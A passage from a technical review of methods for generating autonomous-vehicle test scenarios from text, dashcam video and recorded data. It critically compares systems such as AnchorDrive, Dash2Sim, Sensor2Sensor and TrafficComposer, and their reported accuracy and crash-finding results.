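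Timing is harder still. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) counted an instruction as satisfied if the behaviour began within one second of its time in the recording. Its model satisfied 40.8% of instructions, but the same model without any text satisfied 38.0%, so most of the successes were things the vehicles would have done anyway. At least half of the instructions in the dataset don't state a time, which makes the test harder. Even so, a developer who needs a car to brake at a particular moment can't rely on text alone with a model like this.

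Tung and colleagues also found that vehicles can react to an instruction given to another vehicle before that vehicle acts on it. If Alice tells one car to cut in, the car behind may slow down before the first has moved sideways, which opens a gap and makes the test easier. This happens because some models give every vehicle's controller the whole text or the other vehicles' planned paths.

To measure this, the researchers ran each scene twice. In the second run they removed the instructions but had the instructed vehicles repeat the same motion, so any change in the vehicles around them had to come from the instructions. After eight seconds, between 23% and 83% of nearby vehicles, depending on the design, were more than half a metre from their positions in the first run. The 83% figure came from sharing the text with every vehicle, as ProSim does, although the researchers rebuilt that design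 in their own model and did not test ProSim itself.

The paper's own system, CaFe, lets each vehicle use only its own instruction and what the others have visibly done, and no vehicles changed position in the test. Preventing early reactions this way didn't make the traffic less realistic. CaFe's realism score was 0.763, about the same as the 0.760 of the underlying model without text.

### Letting a language model steer

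A language model can also control the actors directly while the simulation runs. In AnchorDrive, Gemini 2.5 Pro steers a car that is supposed to hit the ego vehicle in a way the user specifies, such as by overtaking and cutting back in too early. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*AnchorDrive*, 2026) tested the system on recorded German motorway traffic.

Gemini receives the vehicles' positions and speeds, the lane layout and a screenshot, and returns accelerations for the next ten frames (0.4 seconds). A language model then reviews this plan. If the plan doesn't advance the requested event or would take a car off the road, Gemini revises it.

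This gets the event right more often than not, but the motion is jerky, and the surrounding vehicles just repeat what they did in the recording. A second stage therefore redraws all the paths:

1. Gemini picks up to ten anchors for each of the two cars. An anchor is a place and time that matters to the event, such as the start of the lane change or the moment just before the collision.
2. A diffusion model, trained on the motorway recordings, starts from random noise and turns it into realistic paths in 50 steps.
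3. At each step, the program nudges the paths to reduce a penalty:

```
J = w1 × J_anchor + w2 × J_avoid + w3 × J_boundary
```

J_anchor is the sum of the squared distances between the paths and their anchors. J_avoid penalises vehicles for getting too close to each other, except for the two meant to collide, and J_boundary penalises leaving the road. The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each term counts. Jiang and colleagues use only a few anchors because following the first path at every frame would also copy its mistakes.

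The first stage is closed loop in the sense that Gemini keeps responding to the changing scene. But Gemini also steers the ego vehicle, so a collision in AnchorDrive doesn't show that a real driving system, which might have braked, would have crashed. If a developer replays the finished paths around a real driving system, the attacking car no longer responds to the ego vehicle, and the test has the same timing problem as the script in Alice's example.

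*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacking car instead of having a language model steer it. DeepSeek-V3 writes the scenario code, using similar examples from recorded junction traffic. The car then learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with rewards for aggressive driving. Afterwards the researchers freeze its behaviour and train the ego vehicle to avoid the attacking car. They also smooth the resulting paths with Bézier curves to remove abrupt sideways movements.

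The code scored 80 on average across six test scenes, but only 65 without checks against the description or voting between several drafts. The score also includes qualities such as how well the code is organised, so it doesn't measure only how closely a scene matched its description. The trained car hit the ego vehicle in 70.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for an earlier method. A car rewarded for aggression may learn an easier way to cause a crash than the one the user described, and the collision rate wouldn't show this.

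The evidence for PCASim's realism is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that vehicles change direction more naturally after smoothing, but their simulator uses a simplified model of how vehicles move.

### Why obedience and realism can conflict

Recordings consist mostly of ordinary driving, so a model trained on them treats ordinary driving as most likely. A test often needs something rare, such as a car that cuts in and immediately brakes. *ECoSim* reports that forcing arbitrary controls onto a scene often leads to implausible behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a vehicle in a similar recorded situation and transfer its behaviour to the new scene. This keeps the motion plausible but limits the user to behaviour found in the recordings. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) likewise says that stronger constraints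 push generated traffic away from real data. It adds that the field lacks measures that cover both realism and whether the traffic meets the constraints.

AnchorDrive has the clearest figures on this conflict because Jiang and colleagues measured both with and without the second stage. They also rebuilt two earlier methods: LLMscenario, in which a language model rewrites the recorded paths directly, and LD-Scene, in which it writes the penalty that guides a diffusion model. The last column compares the two main cars' speeds and accelerations with those in the recordings, and lower values are closer to real driving.

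| Method | Produced the requested event | Distance from real driving |
|---|---|---|
| AnchorDrive, first stage only | 85% | 2.43 |
| AnchorDrive, both stages | 81% | 1.15 |
| LLMscenario | 78% | 7.64 |
| LD-Scene | 55% | 0.72 |

Redrawing the paths more than halved the distance from real driving and eliminated collisions between the two main cars and other traffic, which had occurred in 6% of scenarios. However, it lost the requested event in another 4% of scenarios. LD-Scene's scenarios were the most realistic but followed their descriptions least closely. A trade-off between realism and following the description doesn't explain all the differences, because LLMscenario did worse than AnchorDrive on both.

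The best value in the last column may be above zero. A crash should involve harder braking than ordinary motorway traffic, so a scenario that matches the recordings perfectly may have lost the event that made it worth testing. The measure also compares overall distributions, so one impossible movement can go undetected among many normal ones.

Alice's choice of method depends on how much the timing matters. An ordinary Scenic trigger is enough to make the orange car brake. A car that has to meet the ego vehicle at a crossing point needs a method that plans ahead, such as Rong and colleagues' solver. A learned model suits the cars she never described, as long as they can't react to an instruction before any actor has carried it out.

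Whichever method she uses, she can check the timing from the recorded run. A short program would find when the car that gives way started its final braking, measure both cars' distances from the crossing point at that moment, and compare them with the 15 and 10 metres she asked for.

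## Starting from dashcam video instead of one image

Alice's photograph doesn't show whether the orange car is moving. A few seconds of video from the same dashcam would show that, as well as which car changes lane first and how long each manoeuvre takes. But video doesn't directly give speeds or distances in metres, and, like the photograph, it shows nothing behind the ego vehicle.

### What video adds and what it leaves uncertain

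With video, a program can follow each car from frame to frame. A detector that misses a car in one frame may find it in the next, and a car hidden behind a van may come into view later. A car that stays hidden for the whole clip will still be missing from the scenario.

The camera's own movement makes it harder to measure another car's speed. Suppose the gap to the orange car shrinks from 20 to 15 metres in one second. The orange car was moving at 8 metres per second if the dashcam car was driving at 13, but was standing still if the dashcam car was driving at 5. The program therefore has to work out how the camera moved, usually by tracking things that don't move, such as buildings and lane markings.

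Dashcam video reveals the shape of the camera's path but not its size, because a street in which every object, distance and speed was twice as large would produce the same video. The camera's height can set the scale, but a slight tilt then causes large distance errors, as it does with a single frame. Driving straight ahead also makes the reconstruction harder, because objects near the direction of travel barely shift between frames.

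Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction in *Dash2Sim* using recordings with known camera paths. With only the video and a rough GPS position, they could reconstruct just 43% of the scenes, and the scale of those scenes was typically wrong by a factor of 1.57. With an error that large, a car driving at 30 miles per hour would appear to be going about 47 or 19 miles per hour.

A scale error leaves the timing intact, because it changes distances and speeds by the same factor:

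```
time to collision = gap / closing speed
true scale:    20 m   / 10 m/s   = 2 s
scale × 1.57:  31.4 m / 15.7 m/s = 2 s
```

However, the two versions don't test the driving system equally. To avoid a collision by braking immediately, the ego vehicle has to decelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared in the first version and 3.9 in the second. The order of events and the time between them are therefore the most reliable information to take from an ordinary dashcam video.

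### An early attempt with GPT-4o

Miao, Fainekos and colleagues (2024), in *From Dashcam Videos to Driving Simulations*, had a multimodal model write the scenario straight from the video. They used GPT-4o in two roles, each with its own prompt and examples:

1. The writer receives frames sampled from a crash video and writes a Scenic program. Its prompt contains 20 programs that the researchers wrote by hand, each paired with the simulated video it produces.
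2. CARLA runs the program and records a new simulated video.
3. The judge gives the real and simulated videos a probability between 0 and 1 for each of ten features, such as "leading vehicle stopped".
4. A program subtracts one set of probabilities from the other. If a gap exceeds its threshold, the writer receives a sentence describing the problem and revises the program. This repeats until every gap is small enough.

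The threshold is 0.3 for the weather and for whether the road is urban or a highway, and 0.2 for the other eight features. Miao and colleagues chose a looser threshold for the first two because they consider them less important to the test.

Suppose that a car cuts in ahead of the dashcam car in the rain, but the first simulation shows a stopped car instead. The scores could look like this:

| Feature | Real video | Simulated video | Gap | Result |
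|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Accept |
| Parallel vehicle cutting in | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Ask for a car that cuts in |
| Leading vehicle stopped | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | Ask to remove the stopped car |

The ten features don't include speed, distance, the number of lanes or which side a car comes from. If the car cuts in from the left in the real video and from the right in the simulation, every gap can still be zero. One of the paper's five examples is a car that spins and hits its neighbour, and none of the ten features describes a spin.

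The researchers tried the system on 50 randomly selected videos from a public collection of dashcam crashes. It converted 32 without help, in an average of 1.5 minutes each. The other 18 failed with errors, some because the generated code used a keyword or object that Scenic doesn't support. Returning the compiler's error message to the model, as ScenicNL does, might have fixed some of these. According to Miao and colleagues, a person could fix the failed scripts in minutes, whereas writing a comparable scenario from scratch could take an experienced engineer several hours.

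Miao and colleagues did not formally measure accuracy, so the 64% conversion rate doesn't show how many scenarios matched their videos. They write that the system consistently captures the main driving behaviour, and they planned a study in which experts would rate the conversions. They found that the system struggles with heavy traffic and darkness, and they expect it to do worse on scenes unlike those in its examples.

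Some differences come from the simulator. In one video, an animal tries to cross the road and the dashcam car swerves left. CARLA had no animal model, so a pedestrian crosses instead. The car still swerves, but a driving system may recognise a pedestrian more easily than a deer, or give the pedestrian more room. The judge has a single feature for any "random object on road", so it can't detect the substitution.

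### When the judge and the writer misread the same video

Using GPT-4o as both writer and judge is a problem with video because it can misread the same footage in both roles. Suppose a car on the right edges into the dashcam car's lane so slowly that GPT-4o thinks it is stopped. The writer then puts a stopped car in the scenario. The judge gives "parallel vehicle stopped" a high score for the simulated video, which is correct, but also for the real video, where the car is moving. The gap between the two scores is close to zero, so the program accepts the scenario.

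The feedback loop therefore works best on mistakes that the writer made after interpreting the video correctly, such as leaving out a car it had detected. The loop ran in 17 of the 50 cases, but nobody has published how many of those scenarios it improved.

Using a different model as the judge would help if it made different errors, but *Humanity's First Exam* found that models often fail on the same images. The simulated side of the comparison doesn't need a model, because the simulator already records every car's position. A person could then mark the ten features in the real video, which takes far less time than writing the scenario.

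### Rebuilding the scene with geometry

Geometric methods calculate positions from the video instead of asking a language model to describe it. Dash2Sim, the system that Ghosh and colleagues built, solves the scale problem with street-level photographs whose locations are known. Its main steps are:

1. The dashcam's rough GPS position is enough to find nearby Google Street View images.
2. A program matches details that appear in both the video and the street images, and works out where each camera was. The known locations of the street images then fix the scale and place the drive on a map.
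3. Another program estimates the depth of every pixel in the dashcam frames. It leaves out the street images because they date from another time and show different traffic.
4. Vision models find and track the vehicles, people, cones and signs, and convert each into a three-dimensional box. The program rejects boxes of implausible size and those too far from the ground.
5. The system places everything on a map from OpenStreetMap, in a form that a simulator can run.

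The street images made a large difference on the recordings with known camera paths. The last column shows the typical error in the camera's movement from one position to another.

| Information used | Scenes reconstructed | Scale (1.00 is correct) | Error in movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and rough GPS | 43% | 1.57 | 3.3 m |
| Video, street images and rough GPS | 100% | 1.61 | 4.0 m |
| Video and street images with known locations | 100% | 1.00 | 0.1 m |

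The middle row shows that more pictures of the same street let the reconstruction succeed, but the scale is right only when the program also uses the pictures' locations.

Ghosh and colleagues then applied Dash2Sim to 4,375 dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 American cities and recovered 4,244 scenes, covering about 725 kilometres of driving. The dashcam cars had no laser scanners, so nobody can measure the errors in these scenes directly. The best evidence comes from six daytime scenes in the earlier test set, where the reconstructed points within 20 metres were typically 26 centimetres from the nearest matching point in the laser scan. That distance covers only surfaces that the scanner also picked up.

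The other objects in the scene are less certain than the camera's path. In a separate test, the model that draws the boxes found cones, barrels and similar roadworks objects with an average precision of only 0.21 out of 1, even with help from a laser scanner, though ordinary vehicles are easier to detect. Dash2Sim also smooths each object's path by assuming constant velocity, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true. In a test based on a crash, this could make the sudden braking that mattered most look more gradual.

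Whole scenes were also 3 to 9 metres out of place compared with accurate maps, because Street View's own locations aren't exact. The cars keep their distances from each other, but a sideways shift of that size would move them by roughly one to two and a half lanes. The map can also be wrong. In one example, OpenStreetMap had two lanes where the video shows four.

To find scenes that fit their maps, the researchers replayed each recorded drive in the simulator and scored it as if a driving system had produced it. The real drivers had all driven without incident, so if the car collided with something or left the road in the replay, that suggested an error in the reconstruction or the map. The researchers put 2,201 of the 4,244 scenes into the set for closed-loop testing. An accurate scene can still score low, because the simulator also penalises hard braking and driving in the oncoming lane,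 which roadworks sometimes require.

This check is much harder to use on accident videos. If two cars overlap in the replay of an uneventful drive, the reconstruction is wrong. In the replay of a crash, the cars are supposed to collide, so someone would have to separate the real collision from reconstruction errors. Dash2Sim also doesn't recover traffic lights, and its videos come from daytime driving in good weather.

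### A street with parked cars

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Dash2Sim in reproducing what the camera saw, but it rebuilds less of the traffic. It starts from a video and the camera's pose (its exact position and direction) in each frame. An ordinary dashcam doesn't record pose, so a developer would first have to recover it with a method like Dash2Sim's.

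Cam2Sim detects parked cars in every frame and groups the detections that belong to the same car. It then averages their positions, giving more weight to higher-confidence detections, and decides by majority which way each car faces. This uses video well, because a mistake in one frame has little effect. The user can also move, add or delete cars by hand. Cam2Sim leaves moving vehicles and pedestrians for future work, so it can't yet reproduce a car that cuts in.

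The system renders the camera images with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and can draw it from nearby viewpoints. CARLA simulates the road and the ego vehicle's movement, while the driving system receives images that resemble the original street.

The researchers tested Cam2Sim on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. They compared the rebuilt scene with the real video in 3,144 frames, dividing the area where the two agreed by the total area that either one covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The road scored 0.85 and the cars 0.58. If a car covers the same area in both images, 0.58 means that about 73% of that area overlaps. A research vehicle with accurate positioning and a laser scanner made the recording, so ordinary dashcam footage would probably give worse results.

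Jannussi and colleagues also compared how a simple steering model drove in reality and in simulation, with three runs in each condition. With CARLA's normal images, it left the road or crashed about a fifth of the way along the street every time. With the Gaussian splatting images, it completed all three runs, as it had in reality, but it was outside the corridor of the real runs about two-thirds of the time, typically by half a metre. On a street narrowed by parked cars, that can be enough to cause a collision.

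### What measured data allow

Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores values such as speed from the seconds before a crash. *Study on a Method for Reconstructing Pre-Crash Situations* (2024) uses the recorded speed and yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning, to calculate its path before adding the dashcam video. For each short time step dt, the calculation is:

```
heading = heading + yaw rate × dt
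x = x + speed × cos(heading) × dt
y = y + speed × sin(heading) × dt
```

The program can also use the recorded speed to correct the scale of the reconstruction. If the dashcam car moves at 22 metres per second in the reconstruction but its recorded speed is 14 metres per second, the program can multiply every distance in the scene by 14/22.

*Multisource data alignment and fusion for traffic accident reconstruction* (Cui, 2026) combined recorder data, GPS and video to simulate real accidents. The simulated speeds were within 1 kilometre per hour of the true values, and the vehicle's final position was within 0.3 metres. Cui also reports more than 95% accuracy in reproducing the course of the accident, but this figure is harder to interpret because there is no standard way to score a sequence of events.

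These errors are small enough for most tests. A constant speed error of 1 kilometre per hour puts a car only 1.4 metres out of position after five seconds. But a recorder measures only the vehicle it is in. The other car's movements still have to come from the video if its recorder isn't available, and so do those of pedestrians and cyclists, who don't have recorders. The final position can also be correct even if the approach is wrong.

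Crash videos from the internet rarely come with any of this data, so the method is more practical for a car maker or an accident investigator with access to the vehicle.

### Simulators that generate video

Some developers turn dashcam footage into simulation by training a model to generate what their own car's sensors would have recorded in the same place. They do this without first building a list of actors and positions.

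Waymo (2026) describes such a system, the Waymo World Model, on its website. The model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive environments, and produces both camera images and laser-scanner data. Waymo writes that converting real footage gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality". It supports this with example clips, including drives in Norway and Death Valley, but reports no error figures. Scenic drives are also easier to convert convincingly than crashes in heavy traffic.

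For Waymo's *Sensor2Sensor* paper, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) needed paired recordings of the same moment from a dashcam and from Waymo's sensors, but no such collection existed. They therefore used a form of Gaussian splatting to rebuild about 100,000 ten-second scenes from Waymo's recordings, and rendered each one as dashcam video. They then trained a diffusion model to turn this artificial video back into the real recordings from eight cameras and a laser scanner.

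Wang and colleagues published three kinds of evidence for its fidelity:

- **Comparison with real recordings.** They gave the model video from a camera on a Waymo car's bumper and compared the output with what the car's other sensors had recorded, using 1,000 sequences of three seconds each. Its images were closer to the real ones than those of the earlier methods they adapted. The generated laser data had a 13% lower distance error than the one earlier method in that comparison.
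- **Human ratings.** Twenty-six people ranked the results of three methods on dashcam and internet footage by realism and agreement with the input. They put Sensor2Sensor's images first in about 84% of cases, and its laser data first in 68% of cases for dashcams and 58% for internet videos.
- **Tests with perception software.** Programs trained on real data gave similar results on real and generated data, which the researchers show with examples.

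The comparison with real recordings is the strongest of these because the correct answer is known. But image scores average over the whole picture, so a small distant car could vanish without changing the scores much. Ghosh and colleagues make the same point about cones and signs. The human ranking identifies the best of three results but doesn't show whether that result had every car in the right lane.

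The dashcam also records only part of what the eight cameras cover. The model has to make up most of the view to the sides and behind, including any traffic there. If the driving system checks for a car behind before changing lanes, its decision may depend on a vehicle the model made up. Errors build up over time because each new frame depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues list drift in sequences longer than about 30 seconds as a limitation.

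A more direct test is to compare how the driving system behaves in real and simulated versions of the same situation, as Jannussi and colleagues did on a small scale. Waabi argues for this approach on its website and gives its own simulator an average realism score of 99.7%, but that score doesn't cover scenarios made from dashcam footage. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, the British company Wayve similarly says that tests in its GAIA-3 model closely mirror real driving. A developer who wanted to rely on converted dashcam video would need this kind of comparison for the conversions, and neither Waymo's web page nor the *Sensor2Sensor* paper includes one.

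### Copying one event or varying it

A developer with a crash video can try to copy the event exactly or keep only the behaviour that made it dangerous. An exact copy is suited to investigating one crash, or to checking that a software fix works in the situation that exposed the fault. It requires accurate distances and speeds, which usually have to come from recorder data. As in any open-loop scenario, the timing of even a perfect copy is wrong once the ego vehicle drives differently from the dashcam car, because the other vehicles don't react to the change.

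Miao and colleagues aim for the essential behaviour instead. One of their Scenic programs can produce a road with two or three lanes and either a lorry or a saloon car in front. Safa and colleagues similarly generated 2,000 random variants of each reconstructed crash while keeping its basic geometry. Both approaches make better use of uncertain video because the developer doesn't have to treat one estimated distance as exact.

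The developer has to decide what is essential. Suppose a white car cuts in from the right, 12 metres ahead of the dashcam car and 4 metres per second slower. The essentials could be that the car comes from the right, that it cuts in before the dashcam car brakes, and that the time to collision is about three seconds. The weather, the colour of the car and the number of lanes can vary.

Choosing random values separately can destroy the event. If the gap ranges from 8 to 20 metres and the speed difference from 1 to 6 metres per second, the time to collision ranges from 1.3 to 20 seconds, and at 20 seconds there is hardly any danger. It is safer to choose the time to collision and the speed difference, and calculate the gap from them:

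```
gap = time to collision × speed difference
3 s × 4 m/s = 12 m
3 s × 6 m/s = 18 m
```

This also suits what video measures best, the time to collision, which is correct even when the scale is wrong. Miao and colleagues compared only one simulated video per program with the original because they assumed that all the variants behave the same way. A short script could instead check every variant against the simulator's record and discard those in which the white car comes from the wrong side or cuts in too late.

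## What happens when driving systems are run on generated scenarios

Alice generates scenarios to find out where her driving system fails, which extraction accuracy doesn't measure. Researchers have therefore also run driving systems in generated scenarios and counted the crashes and traffic violations. These counts help show whether the scenarios are useful for testing. They are much weaker evidence that a scenario matches its description, because a driving system can also crash in a scenario that doesn't match.

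### Direct tests of six driving systems

Tu and colleagues ran six driving systems in all 120 of TrafficComposer's scenarios: two industrial-level systems (Apollo and Autoware), three research models (Roach, MMFN and TransFuser), and Behavior Agent, a simple driver that comes with CARLA. In 37 of the scenarios, at least one system crashed or broke a traffic rule.

| Driving system | Crashes and violations in 120 scenarios |
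|---|---|
| Apollo | 7 |
| Autoware | 9 |
| Roach | 14 |
| MMFN | 19 |
| TransFuser | 24 |
| Behavior Agent | 27 |

Behavior Agent failed in at most 27 of the 37 scenarios, so at least 10 exposed failures only in more advanced systems. A developer who used a simple driver like Behavior Agent to filter out "easy" scenarios would have discarded those scenarios.

The scenes come from ordinary drives, which the human drivers presumably completed without incident, so 37 out of 120 is a lot. Random speeds and other default values may have made some scenes harder than the originals. Tu and colleagues didn't run any other set of scenarios in the same way, so the result doesn't show whether less accurate scenes would have exposed fewer failures.

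In one published example, Apollo follows the car in front through a red light and risks colliding with an oncoming car that is turning left. This result probably depends heavily on where the leading car is placed. If a tool had put it in the next lane, Apollo would have had nothing to follow and might have stopped correctly.

The paper's summary calls the 37 scenarios 37 "bugs", but several scenarios could expose the same software defect. Tang and colleagues counted types of collision when they tested LeGEND, which avoided some of this double counting.

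### Using the scenarios as seeds for fuzzing

A fuzzing program alters starting scenarios, called seeds. If Alice's scene is the seed, the program might add rain, move the orange car or add another pedestrian.

Tu and colleagues used two existing fuzzing programs. DriveFuzz looks for collisions, traffic violations and vehicles that get stuck. It can add road users, change where they start and finish, and change the weather and the puddles, including how slippery they are. LawBreaker checks compliance with 24 Chinese traffic laws and changes positions, speeds, vehicle types, weather and time of day. It ran only with an old version of Apollo (6.0), on the LGSVL simulator. DriveFuzz tested the other five systems in CARLA, so Apollo's totals aren't comparable with theirs.

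Each program ran for six hours with each of three sets of seeds: its own, scenes TARGET had built from traffic rules, and scenes from TrafficComposer. The TrafficComposer set had as many scenes as the program had seeds of its own, 40 for DriveFuzz and 10 for LawBreaker. The researchers repeated every run ten times. The table shows the average number of crashes and violations per run.

| Driving system | Original seeds | TARGET's seeds | TrafficComposer's seeds |
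|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 22.1 | 21.8 | 39.1 |
| Autoware | 19.2 | 20.9 | 41.6 |
| Roach | 23.7 | 28.3 | 48.3 |
| MMFN | 22.6 | 25.2 | 43.8 |
| TransFuser | 20.9 | 20.1 | 45.1 |
| Behavior Agent | 36.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |

TrafficComposer's seeds led to 53% to 117% more failures than the original seeds and 33% to 124% more than TARGET's. They also led to the first failure sooner. Apollo, for example, first failed after an average of 13.4 minutes, compared with 31.6 minutes with the original seeds. The differences are statistically significant for all six systems.

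The competing seeds for the five systems in CARLA were very simple. DriveFuzz's seeds have one randomly placed road user and sunny weather, and TARGET's also have one road user besides the ego vehicle. TrafficComposer's seeds have 7.8 road users on average, so a large gain is unsurprising.

The Apollo result is more informative. LawBreaker's ten hand-written seeds had an average of seven other road users, nearly as many as TrafficComposer's, but TrafficComposer's seeds led to 77% more failures. LawBreaker's seeds also did no better than TARGET's, despite having about seven times as many road users. The number of road users therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for Apollo. The scenes also differ in their roads, positions and behaviour, and with only ten seeds in a set, a few that led to unusually many failures could make a large difference.

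### Whether accuracy itself finds more failures

Tu and colleagues also conclude that more accurate scenarios expose more failures. To test this, they gave the same descriptions from their 120 scenes to TARGET, whose specifications were 74.3% accurate, and TrafficComposer, whose specifications were 97.0% accurate. They then used matching pairs of scenarios as seeds and again ran each program for six hours, ten times.

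| Driving system | Failures, 74.3% accurate | Failures, 97.0% accurate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 24.2 | 39.1 | 62% |
| Autoware | 23.6 | 41.6 | 76% |
| Roach | 41.4 | 48.3 | 17% |
| MMFN | 21.0 | 43.8 | 109% |
| TransFuser | 28.6 | 45.1 | 58% |
| Behavior Agent | 41.4 | 55.2 | 33% |

The paper reports a gain of 33% to 109%, but the numbers in its table work out to about 17% for Roach. The table lists 41.4 for both Roach and Behavior Agent, so one of these values may be a copying error. Roach's lower figure would have to be about 36 for its gain to reach 33%.

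A bigger problem is that the two versions differed in more than accuracy, although Tu and colleagues write that accuracy was the only difference. TARGET received only the short text descriptions, so each of its versions lacked lane indices and about five actors. Extra cars give the driving system more to hit and the fuzzing program more to change, so adding five cars in random lanes might have exposed just as many failures.

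Fuzzing is also an awkward way to test how much accuracy matters, because it starts changing the scene immediately. After a few changes to the weather and positions, even a perfect copy of Alice's scene no longer matches her description.

A better experiment would keep the number of actors the same and change only how correct they are. Tu and colleagues already have suitable versions, made by deliberately corrupting the text reading, in which most of the actors should still be present. Running the driving systems directly in those versions, without fuzzing, would show whether failures become rarer as errors increase. A second test could put the right actors in the wrong lanes.

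Scenarios that put vehicles in the wrong lanes might well expose as many failures as scenarios that put them in the correct ones. That would be good news for a developer who wants to find any failure, but it wouldn't help Alice, who wants to know what her driving system does behind an orange car in the middle lane.

### Which failures were the driving system's fault

A crash in a simulation isn't always the driving system's fault. The ego vehicle might be waiting at a red light when another car hits it from behind.

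Tu and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and attributed every failure in the direct tests to the driving system. In fuzzing with TrafficComposer's seeds, they attributed between 80.1% and 88.0% of failures to the driving system, depending on which system was tested. The rest, about 450 of 2,731 failures over all ten runs, had another cause.

For Autoware, Tu and colleagues break down the other causes of failure. Abnormal behaviour by other actors, such as unexpectedly driving into the back of the ego vehicle, caused 9.1% of failures, and the abnormal spawn points mentioned earlier caused the remaining 4.4%. They blame the random changes made during fuzzing. The direct tests support this, since they used the same kind of scenes without the changes and had no such failures.

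The perfect record in the direct tests is still a little surprising, because TrafficComposer's random speeds can make a collision unavoidable if the ego vehicle is already moving fast. The paper gives examples of failures but no rule for deciding who was at fault, so another reviewer might judge fault differently in some of them.

The published shares cover only TrafficComposer's seeds. Its lead in fuzzing would shrink if the other seeds had produced fewer crashes that weren't the driving system's fault. In the worst case for TrafficComposer, every failure from the other seeds was the system's fault. If we then count only the failures from TrafficComposer's seeds that were the system's fault, it would still lead the better alternative by 39% to 79% for five of the six systems, and by about 7% for Behavior Agent.

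### TrafficAlign's collision rates

*TrafficAlign*, from June 2026, generates test scenes without a user request. Tu and colleagues trained a small language model on descriptions of frames from driving videos, separately for each of six regions. The model then generates new scenes like those found in that region.

Their main comparison is with ChatScene, a system from 2024. ChatScene prompts a general language model to think up dangerous scenes, and uses a database of prepared material to turn them into Scenic code. The test had three steps:

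1. Each system generated 40 scenes.
2. A program searched through 50 variants of each scene with a trained driver at the wheel, and kept the two that were most difficult for it.
3. Three drivers, each trained with a different reinforcement learning method, drove in the 80 resulting scenarios.

The driving systems crashed in 82.5% of the tests with ChatScene's scenarios and in 85.2% to 93.3% with TrafficAlign's. These rates are so high because the second step picks the hardest variants the program could find. The search may also have moved those variants some way from the scenes that the language model wrote.

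Each driver receives only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its forward speed, how fast it is turning, and a signal for vehicles in front. It can't detect a car alongside until that car is in front. Without a camera image, it also can't tell a bison from a lorry or see traffic lights, even though one reported measure is how often it ran a red light. Most of the detail that TrafficAlign takes from the videos therefore never reaches the software under test.

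Part of the advantage over ChatScene comes from using a different language model. For Los Angeles, Tu and colleagues also prompted five general models that had not been trained on the videos. Scenes from one of these, Claude Sonnet 4, caused collisions 89.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% for TrafficAlign's. If each driver ran once in each of the 80 scenarios, the difference is about nine crashes in 240 runs, which could be partly chance.

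The number of actors made little difference to the collision rate. The training scenes averaged 13.8 actors for Los Angeles and 2.5 for Yellowstone, but the collision rates were 93.3% and 90.9%.

### Training drivers on the generated scenarios

Tu and colleagues then used 48 of the 80 scenarios to train the three drivers further, and tested them on scenarios held back from both TrafficAlign and ChatScene.

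| Region | Collisions before training | After training on ChatScene | After training on TrafficAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 96.8% | 73.3% | 70.1% |
| New York City | 97.3% | 73.4% | 71.0% |
| Yellowstone | 95.3% | 76.8% | 74.3% |
| Yosemite | 96.5% | 64.1% | 60.4% |
| Small towns in Pennsylvania | 95.6% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Switzerland | 95.4% | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Training on TrafficAlign's scenarios lowered the driving systems' collision rate by 21 to 36 percentage points. Training on ChatScene's scenarios achieved about nine-tenths of that improvement, even though ChatScene doesn't use driving videos. Practice on difficult scenes seems to have mattered much more than where the scenes came from. The systems still crashed in at least 60% of the tests. The true collision rates may be slightly higher than those in the table, because the researchers tested each system every 50 rounds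 of training and reported its best result.

### Ratings of how likely a scene is

Collision rates don't show whether TrafficAlign's scenes resemble real traffic. The student ratings mentioned earlier address this more directly, since they measure how likely a scene seems to occur in the stated place. The ratings cover 100 scenes and averaged 4.55 out of 5 for New York City and 4.63 for Yellowstone.

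Those scores are good, but it is easy to score well on this question. A deer beside a quiet two-lane road is likely in Yellowstone, whichever side it is on. The model could have misread every frame it learned from, for example by counting two lanes instead of three or placing parked cars on the wrong side of the street, and still have produced plausible scenes.

The researchers also compared the wording of generated and real scenes by plotting each description as a point on a chart. TrafficAlign's points overlapped with those for real scenes, while the five general models' points were mostly separate. However, the descriptions of real scenes were extracted from driving videos, apparently in the same way as TrafficAlign's training descriptions. Only TrafficAlign had learned to write in that style, so some of the overlap may reflect style rather than traffic.

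None of these tests measures how closely a scenario matches its source, and the finished scenes have no individual source to match. The closest test of accuracy is the check of 120 specifications described earlier, which compared each specification with the written description rather than the video frame.

### PlannerForge and motion planners

*PlannerForge*, from September 2026, does start from requests. It tests only the motion planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the path and speed, so the test doesn't involve recognising anything in camera images.

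PlannerForge's developers compared it with Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based generator, on 200 requests covering 50 cities. PlannerForge produced 193 scenarios that the planner could run, and Scenario Factory produced 144. The planner collided in 20.0% of PlannerForge's scenarios and 6.1% of Scenario Factory's.

PlannerForge's scenarios appear harder, but the comparison doesn't show that this is because they follow the requests more closely. Scenario Factory can't take a written request, so it received only the name of the city. PlannerForge's scenarios also had seven types of road user instead of four, and this difference in traffic may have made them harder.

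All of PlannerForge's tests are open loop, so if the planner slows down for a pedestrian, the car behind may hit the planner's car. Some of the collisions could therefore be like those that Tu and colleagues decided were not Autoware's fault. A developer would have to review the recordings, as they did, before treating the 20.0% as a failure rate.

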